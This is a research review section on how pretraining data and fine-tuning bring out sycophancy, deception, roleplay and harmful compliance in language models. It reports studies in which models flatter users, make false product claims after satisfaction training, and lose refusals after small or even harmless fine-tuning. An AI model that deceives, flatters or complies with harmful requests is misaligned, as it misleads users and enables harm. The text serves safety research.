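Creative writing made up 1.9% of the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues labeled, but that figure doesn't measure roleplay. Models also learn how different people talk from interviews, forum arguments and diaries, and some fiction contains hardly any dialogue. It is also hard to define how often a base model roleplays, because it is always continuing somebody's text. For example, given half a scene between two pirates, it will write the rest in their voices.

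To play a pirate on request, an assistant must interpret "pretend to be a pirate" as an instruction, then keep up the voice while the user talks about unrelated things. Models probably learn most of the voices from fiction and dialogue, and instruction training probably teaches them to adopt one when asked. Many of the datasets that Yang and colleagues found to be most sycophantic were built around personas, so at least some developers train models on characters during SFT.

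Hahm and colleagues' experiments fit this division. Documents about an invented character did not by themselves make a model behave like that character, whereas 1,000 demonstrations of a trait produced it even without the documents. Fine-tuning can evidently give an assistant a mannerism it did not measurably show before.

Later training can also make a model worse at roleplay, as it did when Costa and Vicente fine-tuned models on code. The pretraining data had not changed, so the amount of fiction in it can't explain the decline.

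To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on roleplay, researchers could pretrain one model with fiction and one without, then fine-tune copies of each with and without roleplay examples. They would ask every copy to continue a script and to play a character on request. If models learn characters' voices mainly from fiction, removing it should harm performance on both tasks. If they learn the habit of adopting a character from instruction training, omitting the roleplay examples should mostly harm performance on the second task.

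Villains are common in fiction, but they are an exception to the idea that common characters are easy to play. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models portrayed characters less faithfully as the characters became less moral. The paper attributes this to safety training suppressing traits such as deceit, selfishness and cruelty. That is plausible, but a convincing manipulator may also be harder to write than a kind friend. Comparing portrayals of the same characters before and after safety training would help separate these explanations.

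Models have more trouble portraying a villain than knowing what one would do. GPT-5.2 almost always chose the misaligned option when Tice and colleagues told it to answer as a misaligned AI. Picking an option from a list only requires predicting what the character would choose, while writing a long scene requires the model to keep producing cruel or dishonest text that its training has made less likely. A model's weak portrayal of a villain is therefore poor evidence that harmful fine-tuning couldn't bring out similar behavior.

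### Harmful compliance

Pretraining text contains many answers to questions and instructions on how to do things. Refusals are presumably much less common, and polite refusals from an AI assistant were rarer still before chatbots became popular. Developers therefore teach refusal as an exception to a general tendency to answer. Fine-tuning that brings back harmful compliance weakens this exception, and the model may not need to have read many examples of people complying with harmful requests.

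Suppose a model without safety training would comply with a harmful request 90% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2.2. If safety training subtracts 6.8 from the log-odds, compliance falls to 1%. If later fine-tuning then cancels about two-thirds of that subtraction, compliance returns to 50%. This calculation does not use the frequency of harmful compliance in the pretraining data, because the behavior comes from the model's general habit of answering.

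Early experiments showed that a small amount of fine-tuning data could strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse. In *LIMA*, a fine-tuning set with only 13 refusals produced a model that responded safely to most sensitive prompts. By late 2023, other researchers had shown that a handful of harmful examples could undo much of a chat model's refusal training, and that even harmless fine-tuning could weaken it.

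More recent open models have the same weakness. Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal in both *Safety Pretraining* and Bach and colleagues' experiments. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can usually weaken its refusals, so developers who release a model's weights can't rely on refusal training alone. Filtering harmful text from the pretraining data has not solved this problem.

Training a model to stop refusing requests in one area can also reduce its refusals in others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests in a single area, either cybersecurity or general safety. They then measured refusals in seven areas, including privacy, bias and toxicity. Refusals sometimes fell in areas they had not targeted, and this spread was greater when the target was general safety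 than when it was cybersecurity.

The spread was greater between areas that the models represented similarly in their earlier layers. Similarity may therefore predict these side effects better than frequency does, as it did for emergent misalignment. Including a small set of data from the affected areas in the fine-tuning largely restored the lost refusals. This could help a well-meaning customer who fine-tunes a model for a narrow purpose, but it would not stop someone who wanted to remove the refusals.

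Fine-tuning can evidently increase sycophancy without increasing harmful compliance, even though both involve giving users what they want. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer agreed with more false beliefs than the original models but refused harmful requests about as often.

### Comparing the four

No study seems to have measured the prevalence of many behaviors and compared it with how much fine-tuning each one needs. Hahm and colleagues come close in one respect, since they fine-tuned models to show several traits using the same number of examples for each. But all the traits started at or near 0%, and the researchers did not measure how common each was in the pretraining data or how few examples would have been enough.

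Comparing these four behaviors can't show whether frequency in pretraining data predicts how easily fine-tuning brings a behavior out. Even if someone measured how common each one is, four data points would be too few to separate the effect of frequency from that of complexity, since flattery takes one sentence and a sustained deception might take weeks. The studies also used different models, amounts of training and definitions of success, so a rise from 12% to 68% in false claims about products can't be compared directly with a rise from 47% to 75% in flattering advice.

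These cases are mainly useful as checks on simple rules, because someone who knew only how common each behavior was in the pretraining data could easily make the wrong prediction. Villains appear often in fiction, but safety-trained models play them poorly. Harmful compliance returns easily, and the general habit of answering questions is enough to explain this. Assistants built on the same base model give in to users on different questions.

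A proper comparison would cover perhaps 30 short habits of similar complexity, such as apologizing, exaggerating or changing the subject. Researchers could estimate how often each habit appears in conversations within a public corpus, then take a model trained on that corpus and fine-tune it on 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples of each. If the simple SFT calculation is right, each tenfold drop in a habit's starting probability should add a roughly constant amount to the training needed to reach 50%, about 2.3 units for rare habits. Researchers should also measure the starting probabilities, to show whether any failure came from the link between corpus frequency and the base model's behavior or from the link between that behavior and the effect of fine-tuning.

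The table gives the main measurements for each behavior and marks the missing ones.

| Behavior | Prevalence in web text | Rate in base models | Effect of fine-tuning | Removal by later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Not measured | 71% to 72% agreement with opinions; 59% to 78% abandonment of correct answers after strong rebuttals | Agreement with opinions rose to 80% to 92% by the end of SFT | Abandonment of correct answers fell to 51% to 61% by the end of SFT, though SFT itself raised it in one model; durability not measured |
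| Deception | Not measured | Not measured | False claims about an absent product feature rose from 12% to 68% after training for user satisfaction | Honesty training lowered the rate; durability not measured |
| Roleplay | Not measured (creative writing was 1.9% of one corpus) | Not measured | 1,000 examples brought out invented traits that started at 0% | Portrayals of villains are weaker, but the effect of safety training has not been isolated |
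| Harmful compliance | Not measured | Not measured | Rose from almost none to 39% in one safety-trained model after brief fine-tuning on mathematics | Safety training cut it to almost none, but the effect was easily undone |
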